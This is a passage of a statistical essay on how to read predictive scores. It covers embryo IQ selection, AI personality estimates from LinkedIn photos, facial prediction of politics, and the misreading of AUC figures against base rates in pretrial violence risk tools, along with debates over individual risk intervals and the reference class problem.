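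If a score has the strength Herasight reports and works as well between siblings as between strangers, the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × 0.41 × 0.71, or about 4.3 points. The factor of 0.71 is included because siblings' genetic scores vary about 71% as much as strangers' do. Among ten embryos, the highest prediction is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 6.6 points, above the couple's mean, and the lowest is equally far below it. The gap between them is about 13 points, close to the Nucleus figure.

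But parents who skip the test would get an average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one, so the expected benefit of testing is about half the gap, and that is only an average over many families. If siblings' IQs correlate 0.5, the highest-scoring embryo has about a 70% chance of growing up to have a higher IQ than one picked at random from the other nine. Still, the benefit has grown over the past decade. *Embryo selection*, a cost-benefit analysis of the technology in 2016 and 2017, put the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at about 3 points, with an upper limit of about 9 for this kind of score.

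The assumption about siblings matters because a genetic score can predict well among strangers partly by picking up differences between families, such as wealth, that have nothing to do with the genes' direct effects. All of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same family, so that part of the score's accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that companies therefore need to test their scores on pairs of siblings. Herasight did so with 4,642 pairs and reports better accuracy within families than existing scores. If a score kept only half of its predictive strength among siblings, the 6.6-point gain would fall to 3.3.

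By contrast, testing an embryo for a single-gene disease can show almost certainly whether that child will develop it. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, gives the example of sickle cell anaemia, which people develop if they have a specific mutation in the HBB genes. Porneso also reports that professional organisations have called the promise of smarter children premature and reckless, while scientists are divided.

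### Personality from a LinkedIn photograph

Recruiters often want to know about applicants' personalities as well as their abilities, but applicants can give flattering answers on a questionnaire. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI system to estimate five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from the LinkedIn photos of 96,000 MBA graduates. They report that these "Photo Big 5" scores predict school rank, pay and career advancement about as well as race, attractiveness and educational background do.

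A 2025 draft by Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues gives figures for both kinds of error. For 273 graduates, the researchers compared scores from two photographs taken an average of eight years apart. The slopes relating one photograph's scores to the other's ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. If we treat these slopes as reliabilities, the 95% margin for one person's trait is more than a standard deviation either way. The draft also gives slopes of 0.93 to 0.96 when the fitted line has to pass through zero, but these are not evidence of consistency, because the scores average about 0.5 and vary so little that two unrelated sets would produce a slope of about 0.95. In the study that developed the method, the scores' correlations with people's own questionnaire answers, which indicate how well the scores measure personality, were between 0.14 and 0.36.

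The career differences were small compared with the variation between individuals. After controlling for school, race, age, attractiveness and features of the photograph, Guenzel and colleagues found that the fifth of men with the most "desirable" traits earned 4.3% more in their first job than the fifth with the least desirable. For women the gap was 4.7%. The men's average pay was $155,000, so their gap was less than $7,000, while the middle half of the men earned between $89,000 and $179,000. A data company estimated the pay from job title, employer, location and similar facts, so the study can't show whether two people in the same position earned different amounts. The photographs alone explained 0.1% of the variation in business school rank for men and 1.2% for women.

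The pay gap sounds substantial next to the racial gaps (3.5% between white and Black men, and 7.3% between white and Black women), but a gap between groups can be a serious injustice and still barely help predict an individual's salary. Adding race to the analysis of men's pay raised the explained variance only from 2.4% to 2.9%, so race is also a poor guide to what one graduate earns.

The researchers' definition of "desirable" can also exaggerate the pay gap. They weight the five traits to best fit the graduates' pay, then compare the pay of the top and bottom fifths of the same graduates. The gap can therefore never be negative, and in a small group chance alone can make it large. Among 217 women from leading schools, the method produced a gap of 15.5% even though none of the five traits had a statistically significant relationship with pay. This is a much smaller problem in the full sample.

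Guenzel and colleagues defend weak predictors with the same argument that supports hiring tests. They note that school rank also explains little of the variation in careers, but employers use it because few other measures do better. The argument is sound, but it is weaker when the correlation is smaller. The pay gaps imply correlations of roughly 0.03 with the controls and, without them, 0.06 for men and 0.08 for women. If job performance were related to the photographs as strongly as pay is, an employer who hired the top fifth by photograph would get 52 to 54 good employees per 100, compared with 50 by hiring at random. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, nevertheless summarised the findings under the heading "These traits strongly predict career outcomes".

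The same article reports that the researchers warned against treating the study as support for using such scores in employment decisions. Their draft explains that even if an employer programmed the software to give equal results across races and sexes, it would still reject some white men, for example, because their faces resemble those of people with less desirable personalities. Applicants would also have less reason to work on their personalities, since someone who became more conscientious might look the same.

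## What an AUC says about a person who is flagged

The AUC of 0.72 from Kosinski's earlier study of ordinary profile pictures is a figure about pairs that people can mistake for a figure about one person. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used photographs of 1,085,795 Facebook and dating-site users in the United States, Britain and Canada who had described themselves as liberal or conservative. The AUC of 0.72 is for the largest group, 862,770 American dating-site users.

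Kosinski's abstract correctly describes the AUC as the share of liberal–conservative face pairs that the algorithm got right. Pairing each of the 463,367 conservatives in that group with each of the 399,403 liberals makes about 185 billion pairs, and in 72% of them the algorithm rated the conservative's face as more conservative. But someone who wants to know a stranger's politics has one photograph and no assurance that the stranger is either a liberal or a conservative.

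Kosinski defines "accuracy" in parentheses as the AUC and uses the word that way in the rest of the paper, but accounts of the result soon stopped mentioning the pairs. Simmons (2021), writing for Stanford's business school, where Kosinski works, reported that the algorithm could correctly predict a person's ideology 72% of the time. Kosinski says much the same in the interview that follows. The headline of Ellwood (2021), *Facial recognition technology can predict a person's political orientation with 72% accuracy*, also applies the figure to a single person.

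The algorithm would classify a smaller share of single faces correctly than of pairs. Suppose that the scores of liberals and conservatives follow bell curves of the same width. An AUC of 0.72 then means that the two averages are 0.82 standard deviations apart. With equal numbers in each group, the best cut-off is halfway between the averages, 0.41 standard deviations from each, and it classifies 66% of people correctly. Pairs are easier because the algorithm has information from two faces. The gap between a random conservative's score and a random liberal's averages 0.82 and, on the same scale, has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The algorithm ranks a pair correctly unless the gap is more than 0.82/1.41 = 0.58 of its own standard deviations below its average, so it ranks 72% of pairs correctly.

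Even the 66% applies only to people who fit one of the two labels. On the dating site, 27% of users called themselves conservative and 23% liberal. Kosinski left out the other half, most of whom had chosen "centrist" or said they didn't know. That is reasonable in a test of whether liberals and conservatives look different, but anyone who ran the algorithm on the whole site would have to label those people too. If half of them were labelled conservative, only about 35% of all the users given that label would have called themselves conservative.

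The paper's comparisons between methods are more reliable because they all use the same scale. Among Facebook users, the algorithm ranked 73% of pairs correctly, and a 100-question personality test ranked 66% correctly. Earlier studies, which used other photographs, imply that human judges rank about 55% correctly. When Kosinski compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, the algorithm ranked 68% of pairs correctly in the main sample. This is good evidence that profile pictures contain political information beyond demographics.

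An AUC can also be turned into a correlation. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, sets out the two steps. The first finds d, the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, by multiplying the z-score that corresponds to the AUC by √2. The second is

r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

where p is the base rate. For an AUC of 0.72, d is 0.82, and with two groups of equal size r is .38. With a base rate of 10%, the same AUC gives an r of only .24, because there is less variation to explain when nearly everyone belongs to the same group. Kosinski's exclusions matter here as well. If political views follow a bell curve and the omitted users were in the middle of it, the correlation across everyone on the site would be about .31.

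### What a flag adds to the base rate

An AUC is based on comparing pairs of one person with the outcome and one without, however rare the outcome is. Judges and doctors don't see the two groups in equal numbers. When a tool flags someone, they need to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The PPV depends heavily on the base rate.

Call the base rate π. Suppose that the tool flags a share s of the people who have the outcome (its sensitivity) and a share q of those who don't (its false positive rate). Correct flags then make up πs of the whole population, and false alarms make up (1 − π)q, so

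PPV = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Dividing the correct flags by the false alarms gives a version that is easier to use:

odds that a flagged person has the outcome = π/(1 − π) × s/q

The first term is the odds before anyone consulted the tool. The second, s/q, is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more often the tool flags people with the outcome than people without it. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If the likelihood ratio is 3, a flag raises the odds to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

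If a tool's scores follow bell curves of equal width for people with and without the outcome, an AUC of 0.70 means that the two groups' averages are 0.74 standard deviations apart. A cut-off that flags 10% of people without the outcome is 1.28 standard deviations above their average but only 0.54 above the average of people with the outcome, so it flags about 29% of people with the outcome. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.9. The table shows the results for 1,000 people.

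| Base rate | People with the outcome | Correct flags | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 147 | 50 | 75% |
| 10% | 100 | 29 | 90 | 25% |
| 3% | 30 | 9 | 97 | 8% |

The tool, its AUC and its cut-off are the same in all three rows, but the share of flags that are correct falls from three in four in the first row to one in twelve in the last. In the last row, the tool also misses 21 of the 30 people it is meant to find.

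A stricter cut-off raises the PPV, but slowly. If the tool wrongly flags only 1% of people without the outcome, the likelihood ratio rises to 5.7. At a 3% base rate the PPV is then 15%, but the tool finds only about 6% of true cases. For half its flags to be right, the cut-off would have to be so high that it flagged roughly one person in 800,000. A tool that found half the true cases, with half its flags right, would need an AUC of about 0.94.

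The PPV is an average over everyone above the cut-off, including a few people with very high scores. Someone who just reaches the cut-off therefore has a lower risk than the PPV. In the example, that person's chance of having the outcome is 18% at a base rate of 10%, and under 6% at a base rate of 3%.

### Predicting violence before trial

Many American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. One common tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), scores how likely defendants are to miss a court date or commit a new crime. It also separately flags people with an elevated risk of violent crime (University of New Mexico, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*).

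Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the rate of violent arrests before trial at 2–5% in most places. At a base rate of 3%, Pollanen calculates, a tool would need a likelihood ratio of at least 32.3 for its "high risk" flag to be right at least half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios between 2 and 6.

The main evidence for that range comes from a public dataset of 4,743 defendants from Broward County, Florida, who were scored with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The "high risk" label covered 39.6% of the people whom police later arrested for violence and 9.2% of the others. The likelihood ratio was therefore 4.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 5.8. A relatively high share of the defendants, 17.3%, were later arrested for violence, so the PPV was 47%.

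The next table applies the same likelihood ratio to other base rates. A rate of 25% is typical of arrests for any crime.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed for a 50% PPV | PPV if the likelihood ratio is 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 59% |
| 17.3% | 4.8 | 47% |
| 5% | 19 | 18% |
| 3% | 32 | 12% |
| 2% | 49 | 8% |
| 1% | 99 | 4% |

The bottom row is plausible. *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Pretrial Justice Institute, 2020) reports that only 1% of people released in Washington, DC, are arrested for a violent crime.

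These projections assume that COMPAS would separate people equally well if the outcome were a violent felony before trial, which is narrower than the outcome in the Broward data. It might do better or worse. Results for violence flags vary from place to place. *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, from the American association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), reports that 89–91% of flagged people had no arrest for a violent crime, close to Pollanen's projection. The figures for Cook County, Illinois, are much worse. In The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, the director of a Chicago bond fund says that 1% of people with the PSA's violence flag had a new violent arrest, compared with 0.5% of those without it.

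The PSA's funder, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, gave a far more favourable account. Its report *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment-Court* (2014) called the tool "highly accurate" at identifying the small group of Kentucky defendants at elevated risk of violence, because flagged defendants had violent arrests at 17 times the rate of the rest. But a ratio doesn't show how high either rate is. If 0.5% of unflagged defendants had a violent arrest, the rate among flagged defendants would be 8.5%, and the flag would be wrong for more than nine in ten of them.

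The foundation's figure suggests that the flag can separate people better than Pollanen allows. If the tool flagged one defendant in 20 and the unflagged rate was 0.5%, its likelihood ratio would be about 10. But the overall base rate would then be only 0.9%, so a 50% PPV would require a likelihood ratio of about 110. A later study in Kentucky was also less favorable to the tool, with AUCs for violence of 0.64 to 0.66, according to Pollanen.

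*The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools* called such tools "virtually useless" for identifying who will commit violence if released before trial. That is a fair description of a flag with a PPV of 10%, if "identifying" means picking out the right people. But the scores still contain information. With COMPAS's error rates and a 3% base rate, flagged defendants would be six times as likely as unflagged defendants to have a violent arrest (12% versus 2%).

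### Recalibration and unequal policing

Pollanen proves that recalibrating a tool, by rescaling its scores to match the observed rates, can't raise its likelihood ratio. If the rescaling keeps everyone in the same order, the same people are above the corresponding cut-off on the new scale, so the correct flags and false alarms don't change.

Recalibration can still be useful, because a judge would learn more from a calibrated risk of 12% than from the words "high risk". It can also change who is flagged if the cut-off is a fixed probability, as it did with ADNEX. But moving the cut-off on the original scores could have produced the same balance of misses and false alarms.

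Pollanen also argues that heavy policing makes flags less reliable. Many tools count markers such as previous arrests and pending charges, and people in heavily policed areas have more of these even if they will never be violent. In a worked example, two groups are equally violent, and a tool flags people who have enough of ten risk markers. Among people who will not be violent, each marker is present in 15% of the first group and 35% of the second. At a 3% base rate, the PPV is 64% in the first group and 11% in the second.

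The numbers are invented, and no known tool comes near the first group's likelihood ratio of 57. The difference is smaller in the real data. Among Broward County defendants with no later violent arrest, COMPAS labelled 14.2% of Black defendants high risk, compared with 4.9% of white defendants. This is consistent with Pollanen's model but doesn't show that policing is the cause. A tool will usually raise more false alarms in a group with higher average scores, whatever made the scores higher.

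### The warning label and the 50% benchmark

Pollanen proposes printing a warning on risk reports that courts use in detention decisions. The warning would state that a violence flag "does NOT mean the defendant will be violent", that the flag is right about one time in nine, well below "more likely than not", and that preventing one violent offence would mean detaining nine flagged defendants.

Such a label would correct the most natural misreading of "high risk". But the one-in-nine figure is based on an assumed likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, and courts would need local numbers. Using the bond fund director's numbers for Cook County, the figure would be one in 100. The label also omits the rate among unflagged defendants, so a judge who reads only that most flags are wrong might reasonably, but mistakenly, ignore them.

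Using "more likely than not" as the threshold is a choice, as Pollanen acknowledges, and it suits only cases in which both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the PPV is 11%, detaining everyone who is flagged makes sense only if a violent offence is at least eight times as bad as a needless detention. Some people would accept that ratio, while others would demand a threshold far above 50%. Pollanen cites a cost-benefit analysis by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that reached the latter conclusion. For something milder than jail, such as regular check-ins, 11% might be high enough, and Pollanen's argument does not extend to such measures.

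### Defendants whom judges did not release

Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if they had been free. Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which compares released people's scores with their later arrests and missed court dates. This leaves out detained people, who are not a random sample. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research reports that 36% of people booked into the Pierce County jail stayed there, and that people with higher PSA scores were more likely to stay.

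The true base rate may therefore be higher than 3%. A higher base rate lowers the likelihood ratio that a tool needs, so leaving out the detained defendants makes the task look harder than it is. This makes the analysis less conservative, although Pollanen says it makes it more so. Pollanen's robustness check is a better reply, because doubling the base rate to 6% still leaves a required ratio of about 16.

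With a likelihood ratio of 6, the top of Pollanen's range, half the flags would be right at a base rate of about 14%. Suppose that 3% of released defendants have a violent arrest and that judges detain 36% of all defendants, as in Pierce County. For the overall rate to reach 14%, about 34% of the detained defendants would have to commit violence if released, more than eleven times the rate among those actually released. Pollanen cites a study which found that releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by about half a percentage point. That suggests a much smaller difference between detained and released defendants, although borderline defendants are probably less dangerous than the people every judge would detain.

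The missing defendants have a second effect, which Pollanen's paper does not discuss. If judges detain most of the highest scorers, the tool's measured performance falls, as a hiring test's does when researchers can study only the applicants who were hired. Salgado notes that this kind of selection can make an AUC too low, so the estimate of 2 to 6 may also be somewhat low.

Pollanen's last argument is that if the detained defendants are much more dangerous, judges have already identified them without the algorithm. That doesn't follow where judges used the algorithm to decide whom to detain.

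None of this closes the gap for violence at a base rate of 3%, but the gap is much smaller for more common outcomes. If between 20% and 30% of defendants have a new arrest of any kind, a likelihood ratio of 4.3 gives a PPV of 52–65%. Rates also rise when researchers follow people for longer. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues report that 45.4% of the people in the data behind PATTERN, the federal prison tool, had a new arrest or returned to custody within three years of release. At that base rate, a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would make half the flags correct. Violent arrests were rarer, at 15%. Of the men whom PATTERN would have classed as high risk for violence, only 35% had a new arrest or returned to custody.

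### The argument over AUC

The AUC was 0.70 in every row of the worked example, while the PPV ranged from 8% to 75%. Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault that the AUC stays the same when the PPV changes.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues think the AUC lets agencies hide important decisions about where to put the cut-off. The Justice Department has changed PATTERN's cut-offs several times, partly to reduce racial disparities. Those changes affected which prisoners counted as high risk but could not affect the AUC. The department also called PATTERN "neutral" in 2020 because its AUCs were nearly equal across racial groups. Equal AUCs mean that the tool ranks people about equally well within each group, but they don't show that the "high risk" label is right equally often for each group, or that people who would not reoffend are equally likely to get the label in each group.

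Ryan Baker and four co-authors replied in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* that most of these complaints apply to any single measure. They cite a Wisconsin system for predicting which pupils would drop out of school. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues had pointed out that its predictions were accurate but had no effect on graduation rates. As Baker and his co-authors say, a different measure of accuracy would not have made the school's interventions work.

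They also object to the critics using simple accuracy to judge the AUC. The worked example supports this objection, since at a 3% base rate the tool classifies 88% of people correctly, while flagging nobody would classify 97% correctly. Experts quoted by The Appeal similarly say that tools calibrated to be as accurate as possible would predict that every defendant is unlikely to commit violence before trial.

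The critics use an AUC of about 0.77 and a base rate of 15% to estimate that PATTERN's violence tool misclassifies around 7.5% of people on average. Their formula treats every possible arrangement of errors as equally likely. If the scores instead follow bell curves of equal width, no cut-off gets the error rate below about 14%, which is hardly better than the 15% from flagging nobody.

Baker and colleagues concede that there is no universal AUC, such as 0.70, above which a model is good enough, that the AUC doesn't measure calibration, and that nobody should rely on it alone. When only some cut-offs are realistic, they suggest using a partial AUC, which covers just that part of the range. For example, a school that can help only 5% of its pupils doesn't need to know how a model performs when it flags 90% of them.

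The reply is persuasive for a researcher choosing between two models before anyone has set a cut-off, because the AUC doesn't change with the base rate and is therefore useful for comparing tools tested in different counties. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues have the better case when a judge has one flagged defendant. The judge needs the PPV at the cut-off the court uses, and the AUC is useless for this because the PPV depends on the base rate.

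The reply also goes too far when it says that AUC values are universal and can safely be compared between data sets. An AUC does not depend on how common the outcome is, but it does depend on who is in the sample. Kosinski reached 0.72 after leaving out everyone who was neither liberal nor conservative. If those users were in the middle politically, the same algorithm would have an AUC of about 0.65 for telling the site's conservatives from everyone else on it.

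## Whether a group's rate is a probability for one person

In Broward County, police later arrested 47% of the defendants with the "high risk" label for violence. It seems natural to tell a judge that the next defendant with that label has a 47% chance of such an arrest. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) argued in *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments* that this inference from the group to the person is invalid. They calculated margins of error for two widely used tools and concluded that the estimates for individuals were "virtually meaningless".

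Over the next eight years, several critics showed that their calculation was wrong. Applying a group's rate to one person is also difficult because everyone belongs to many groups with different rates.

### From 129 people to one

The two tools were the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which has 12 items, and Static-99, which has 10 and covers sexual violence. Both sort offenders into score categories and give the share of past offenders in each category who reoffended. In the data behind Static-99, 52% of the 129 people who scored 6 or more committed new sexual violence within 15 years.

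Those 129 people are only a sample, so the true rate for people with such scores could be somewhat higher or lower. Hart and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals with a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

[θ + z²/2n ± z√(θ(1 − θ)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here θ is the observed rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96. For θ = 0.52 and n = 129, the interval runs from 43% to 60%, and nobody disputes this calculation.

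Hart and colleagues also wanted a margin of error for one person, whom they called Jones. They acknowledged that no standard method would give them one for these tools, so they used what they described as an ad hoc procedure. They kept θ at 0.52 and set n to 1:

(0.52 + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 + 0.96)) / 4.84 = (2.44 ± 2.16) / 4.84

This interval runs from 6% to 95%. They took it to mean that one can be 95% certain that Jones's probability of reoffending lies in that range. The table gives some of their other results.

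| Tool and score category | People | Reoffended | Group interval | "Individual" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRAG, lowest | 11 | 0% | 0–26% | 0–79% |
| VRAG, middle | 116 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% |
| VRAG, highest | 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 21–100% |
| Static-99, score 0 | 107 | 13% | 8–21% | 0–84% |
| Static-99, score 6 or more | 129 | 52% | 43–60% | 6–95% |

All the individual intervals overlapped, even those for the VRAG's lowest and highest categories. Many of the group intervals overlapped too. The paper counted only three distinct levels of risk among the VRAG's nine categories, and two among the Static-99's seven. It advised professionals to use such tools with great caution or not at all when a mistake would be serious. It did not object to using them for low-stakes decisions, such as how many office visits to schedule.

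### Why the individual intervals fail

Wilson's formula includes n because a small sample gives a poor estimate of a group's rate. The estimate for Jones's category is based on 129 people, even when a psychologist applies it to Jones. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, replied that the formula is meaningless with 1 in place of n. It would describe a study of one person, where the reoffending rate could only be 0 or 1, not 0.52.

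In a real study of one person, the observed rate can only be 0% or 100%, and the formula then gives an interval of 0–79% or 21–100%, respectively. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, note that even these intervals are unreliable. If the true risk is 20%, the interval excludes it whenever the person reoffends, so it contains the true risk only 80% of the time.

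A card game that Hart and colleagues used as an illustration shows the mistake. A player draws one card from a full deck and wins unless it is a diamond. The chance of winning is exactly 75%, but their method gives an interval of 12–99% for a single draw. They concluded that the player can't be highly confident of winning. That is true, but it follows from the 75% chance alone, and there is no added uncertainty about whether the chance is 12% or 99%. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, points out that 75 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the player wins, even if they play only once.

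Likewise, the interval of 43–60% measures uncertainty about the rate in Jones's category. A larger sample would reduce that uncertainty, but whether Jones will reoffend would still be close to a coin toss.

An interval for the outcome itself would not help either. Hanson, who co-developed Static-99, and Howard objected in 2010 that an interval for a yes-or-no outcome nearly always runs from 0 to 1. If someone's risk is 30%, predicting "no" is right 70% of the time. A prediction that must be right 95% of the time therefore has to allow for both outcomes, unless the risk is below 5% or above 95%.

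The width of such an interval is therefore a very poor measure of how good a tool is. Suppose one tool assigns everyone a 30% risk, while another correctly assigns a quarter of people a 90% risk and the rest a 10% risk. The first has an AUC of 0.50 and the second about 0.86. Both would produce an interval from 0 to 1 for every person.

### Deciding without certainty

Mossman and Sellke also argued that Hart and colleagues had misunderstood what the estimates are for. Suppose the law allowed the state to confine anyone whose risk of reoffending was above 30%. The whole interval for Jones's category lies above 30%, so a more exact estimate would be unlikely to change the decision. If the threshold were 50%, the true rate might be below it, but Mossman and Sellke say it is still sensible to act on the best estimate, which is 52%.

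Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had developed the VRAG, replied in *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?* (2008). They cited more than 40 evaluations of the VRAG and a related tool, covering about 8,000 people in seven countries, and described the predictive effects as large. They argued that someone has to decide whether to release a patient, and that without such tools these decisions would be less accurate, so more people would become victims or more offenders would stay locked up needlessly.

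Hart and colleagues replied that statistical methods had beaten clinical judgement in only about 45% of the studies in a review by Grove and Meehl. In the rest, clinicians did as well or better. This is a weak defence, because it groups the ties with the clinicians' wins. It also doesn't show that a clinician's estimate for Jones would have a smaller margin of error. Imrey and Dawid argue more generally that if a decision about Jones requires a narrow interval for his own risk, every method of assessing risk fails, including an interview with a psychiatrist.

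### The second attempt

Replying to Mossman and Sellke, Hart and colleagues admitted that their procedure had conceptual and statistical problems. They blamed the tools' developers for not using logistic regression, which fits a curve relating scores to the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Cooke and Michie tried to produce individual intervals with logistic regression in 2010, but they used a formula for continuous outcomes such as height. That formula requires the spread of outcomes around the fitted line to be constant, which isn't true of yes-or-no outcomes.

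Hart and Cooke used logistic regression correctly in 2013. Their data covered 90 Canadian sex offenders, 16 of whom (18%) were investigated, charged or convicted again over an average of about four years. According to *Showdown looming over predictive accuracy of actuarials* (2013), a blog post by the forensic psychologist Karen Franklin, their experimental tool had an AUC of 0.72, similar to those of established tools. Of the third of offenders with the highest scores, 33% reoffended, compared with 10% of the others. But when Hart and Cooke calculated an interval for each offender's estimated risk, only one of the 90 had a risk clearly above the 18% average. They concluded that this uncertainty was fundamental and that no new statistical technique could overcome it.

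Imrey and Dawid examined Hart and Cooke's published computer code and found that the intervals were ordinary confidence intervals for the average risk of each group of people with the same score. The intervals were wide because Hart and Cooke had fitted a four-variable model to data with only 16 reoffenders.

Such intervals shrink as the sample grows. With 30 people in the high-risk group and 60 in the low-risk group, the 95% intervals for the two rates are about 16–50% and 2–18%, which overlap slightly. With 100 times as many people and the same rates, the intervals would be 32–35% and 9–11%. Hart and Cooke had good evidence that 90 people are too few to build a tool on, but had not found a limit that applies to all tools.

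### What one outcome per person cannot reveal

Hart and colleagues were right that people in the same category may differ. Some of the 129 people in Jones's category may have been far more dangerous than others for reasons that Static-99 does not measure. But Imrey and Dawid show that such data contain no information about how much these people differ.

They compare two imaginary populations. In the first, every person has a 60% risk of reoffending. In the second, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the other 40% never will. If researchers pick two people at random from the first population, the chance that both reoffend is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The chance that just one does is 48%, and the chance that neither does is 16%. The probabilities are the same for the second population, and they would also match for any larger sample. So researchers who record one outcome per person can't tell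 the two populations apart, however many people they follow.

Observing people repeatedly would distinguish the two populations. Over five similar periods, everyone in the second population would reoffend either every time or never, but only about 9% of people in the first would be that consistent. Doctors can collect such data on migraines or epileptic seizures and use a patient's history to estimate that patient's own risk. A court can't repeatedly release Jones to gather the same kind of evidence.

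Imrey and Dawid therefore call the figure from a risk tool "individualized" rather than individual. It is the average risk among people who resemble Jones on the characteristics the tool records. Barreñada and colleagues define a patient's estimated risk in much the same way. If Jones has some further risk of his own, these data provide no interval for it.

Mossman uses a story about pennies to explain why the average can still be the right number to act on. Two sisters bet on whether a penny from one of nine jars came from the Denver mint, using tickets that pay a dollar if it did. The numbers for the nine jars are those of the VRAG's nine categories. The sisters have seen 111 pennies from Jar 4, 19 of them from Denver. One sister, who has only these results to go on, can value a ticket for the next penny from Jar 4 at about 17 cents without knowing anything special about that penny.

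The other sister has heard that the share of Denver pennies changed steadily from year to year, and each jar holds one year's pennies. She uses the results from all the jars to estimate the share in Jar 4 at 16–24%, and would buy a ticket for 17 cents. Both sisters are reasoning well, but they assign different probabilities to the same penny because they know different things.

A defendant differs from a penny in important ways. The sisters know only which jar a penny came from, while a judge may know about a defendant's job, family and drinking. The defendant may also come from a different population than the people in the tool's data, and Mossman concedes that people with the same score reoffend at different rates in different places. Mossman also doesn't think that the logic of betting justifies locking people up, but that objection is moral and legal and has nothing to do with confidence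 intervals.

### One defendant, several rates

Hart and colleagues noted that Grove and Meehl, prominent defenders of statistical prediction, conceded a point to the other side in their 1996 review. Grove and Meehl called the choice of a group for calculating one person's probability "a real problem, not a fallacious objection". Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Daniel, an invented defendant, is 23, has a job and has one previous conviction for violence. A county has records of 2,000 people it released in earlier years.

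| Group that includes Daniel | People | Reoffended | Rate | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone released | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 18–22% |
| Under 25 | 500 | 150 | 30% | 26–34% |
| Employed | 800 | 96 | 12% | 10–14% |
| Under 25 and employed | 150 | 27 | 18% | 13–25% |
| Under 25, employed, one violent conviction | 12 | 3 | 25% | 9–53% |

All five rates are correct, and Daniel belongs to all five groups. A prosecutor could quote 30% and a defence lawyer 12% without either misstating a fact.

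The narrowest group seems the obvious choice because it takes account of the most information about Daniel, but it has only 12 people, and its rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 53%. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a study of risk tools in criminal justice, describes the same trade-off. The more predictors a tool includes, the more closely the comparison group resembles the defendant, but the fewer people it contains. If Daniel's group were also defined by his street, employer and date of birth, he would be the only member.

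A statistical model avoids this problem by using data from people who are similar but not identical, as the second sister did with the other jars, but it then depends on assumptions about how risk changes from one group to the next. Imrey and Dawid fitted a model to the Static-99 categories that assumes a steady rise in risk. The model's intervals were narrower than Wilson's for most categories, and by Hart and colleagues' standard, the number of distinct risk levels rose from two to four. But for people with a score of 0, the model's interval was 5–10%, although 13% of them had reoffended. The model's estimate may be nearer the truth than the observed rate, which came from 107 people and could be an odd result. Still, someone with that score could be told 13% or about 7%, depending on the method.

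Good calibration doesn't settle which figure to use. Suppose a tool considers only age and gives everyone under 25, including Daniel, a risk of 30%. That is perfectly calibrated for under-25s as a group, but in the county's records, the rate is 18% for those with jobs and 35% for those without. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that anyone interpreting a person's score usually knows more than one fact about that person, and must first decide which group's calibration matters.

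Evidence can still rule out some estimates of a person's risk. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that nobody can measure an individual probability, but a model must be wrong if its average prediction for a large group doesn't match the group's actual rate. The age-only tool predicts 45 reoffenders among the 150 employed under-25s, but there were 27. This is a good reason not to use the tool's 30% for Daniel, although it doesn't prove that his risk is 18%.

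Philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) distinguishes two versions, one about whether a correct group exists and one about whether anyone could find out which group it is. It reports the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that practically every theory of probability faces some version of the problem, including theories that don't define probability as a frequency. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it isn't really a problem, because people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the groups they care about. That works well for an insurer, which knows which groups affect its costs, but it helps Daniel less because he may disagree with the court about which groups matter.

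In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) examined two approaches to individual risk, one starting from groups and the other from individual risks. The first never becomes entirely satisfactory. The second gives essentially unique values, but only relative to a stated body of information, and usually nobody can compute them. Dawid still thinks individual risk can be a useful idea in practice if people are aware of the pitfalls.

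That seems right, and it suggests that a judge can reasonably use the fact that, of 150 employed people under 25 whom this county released, 18% reoffended. It is acceptable to shorten this to "Daniel's risk is 18%" as long as everyone remembers which facts about Daniel went into the figure and which did not.

### Group data in court

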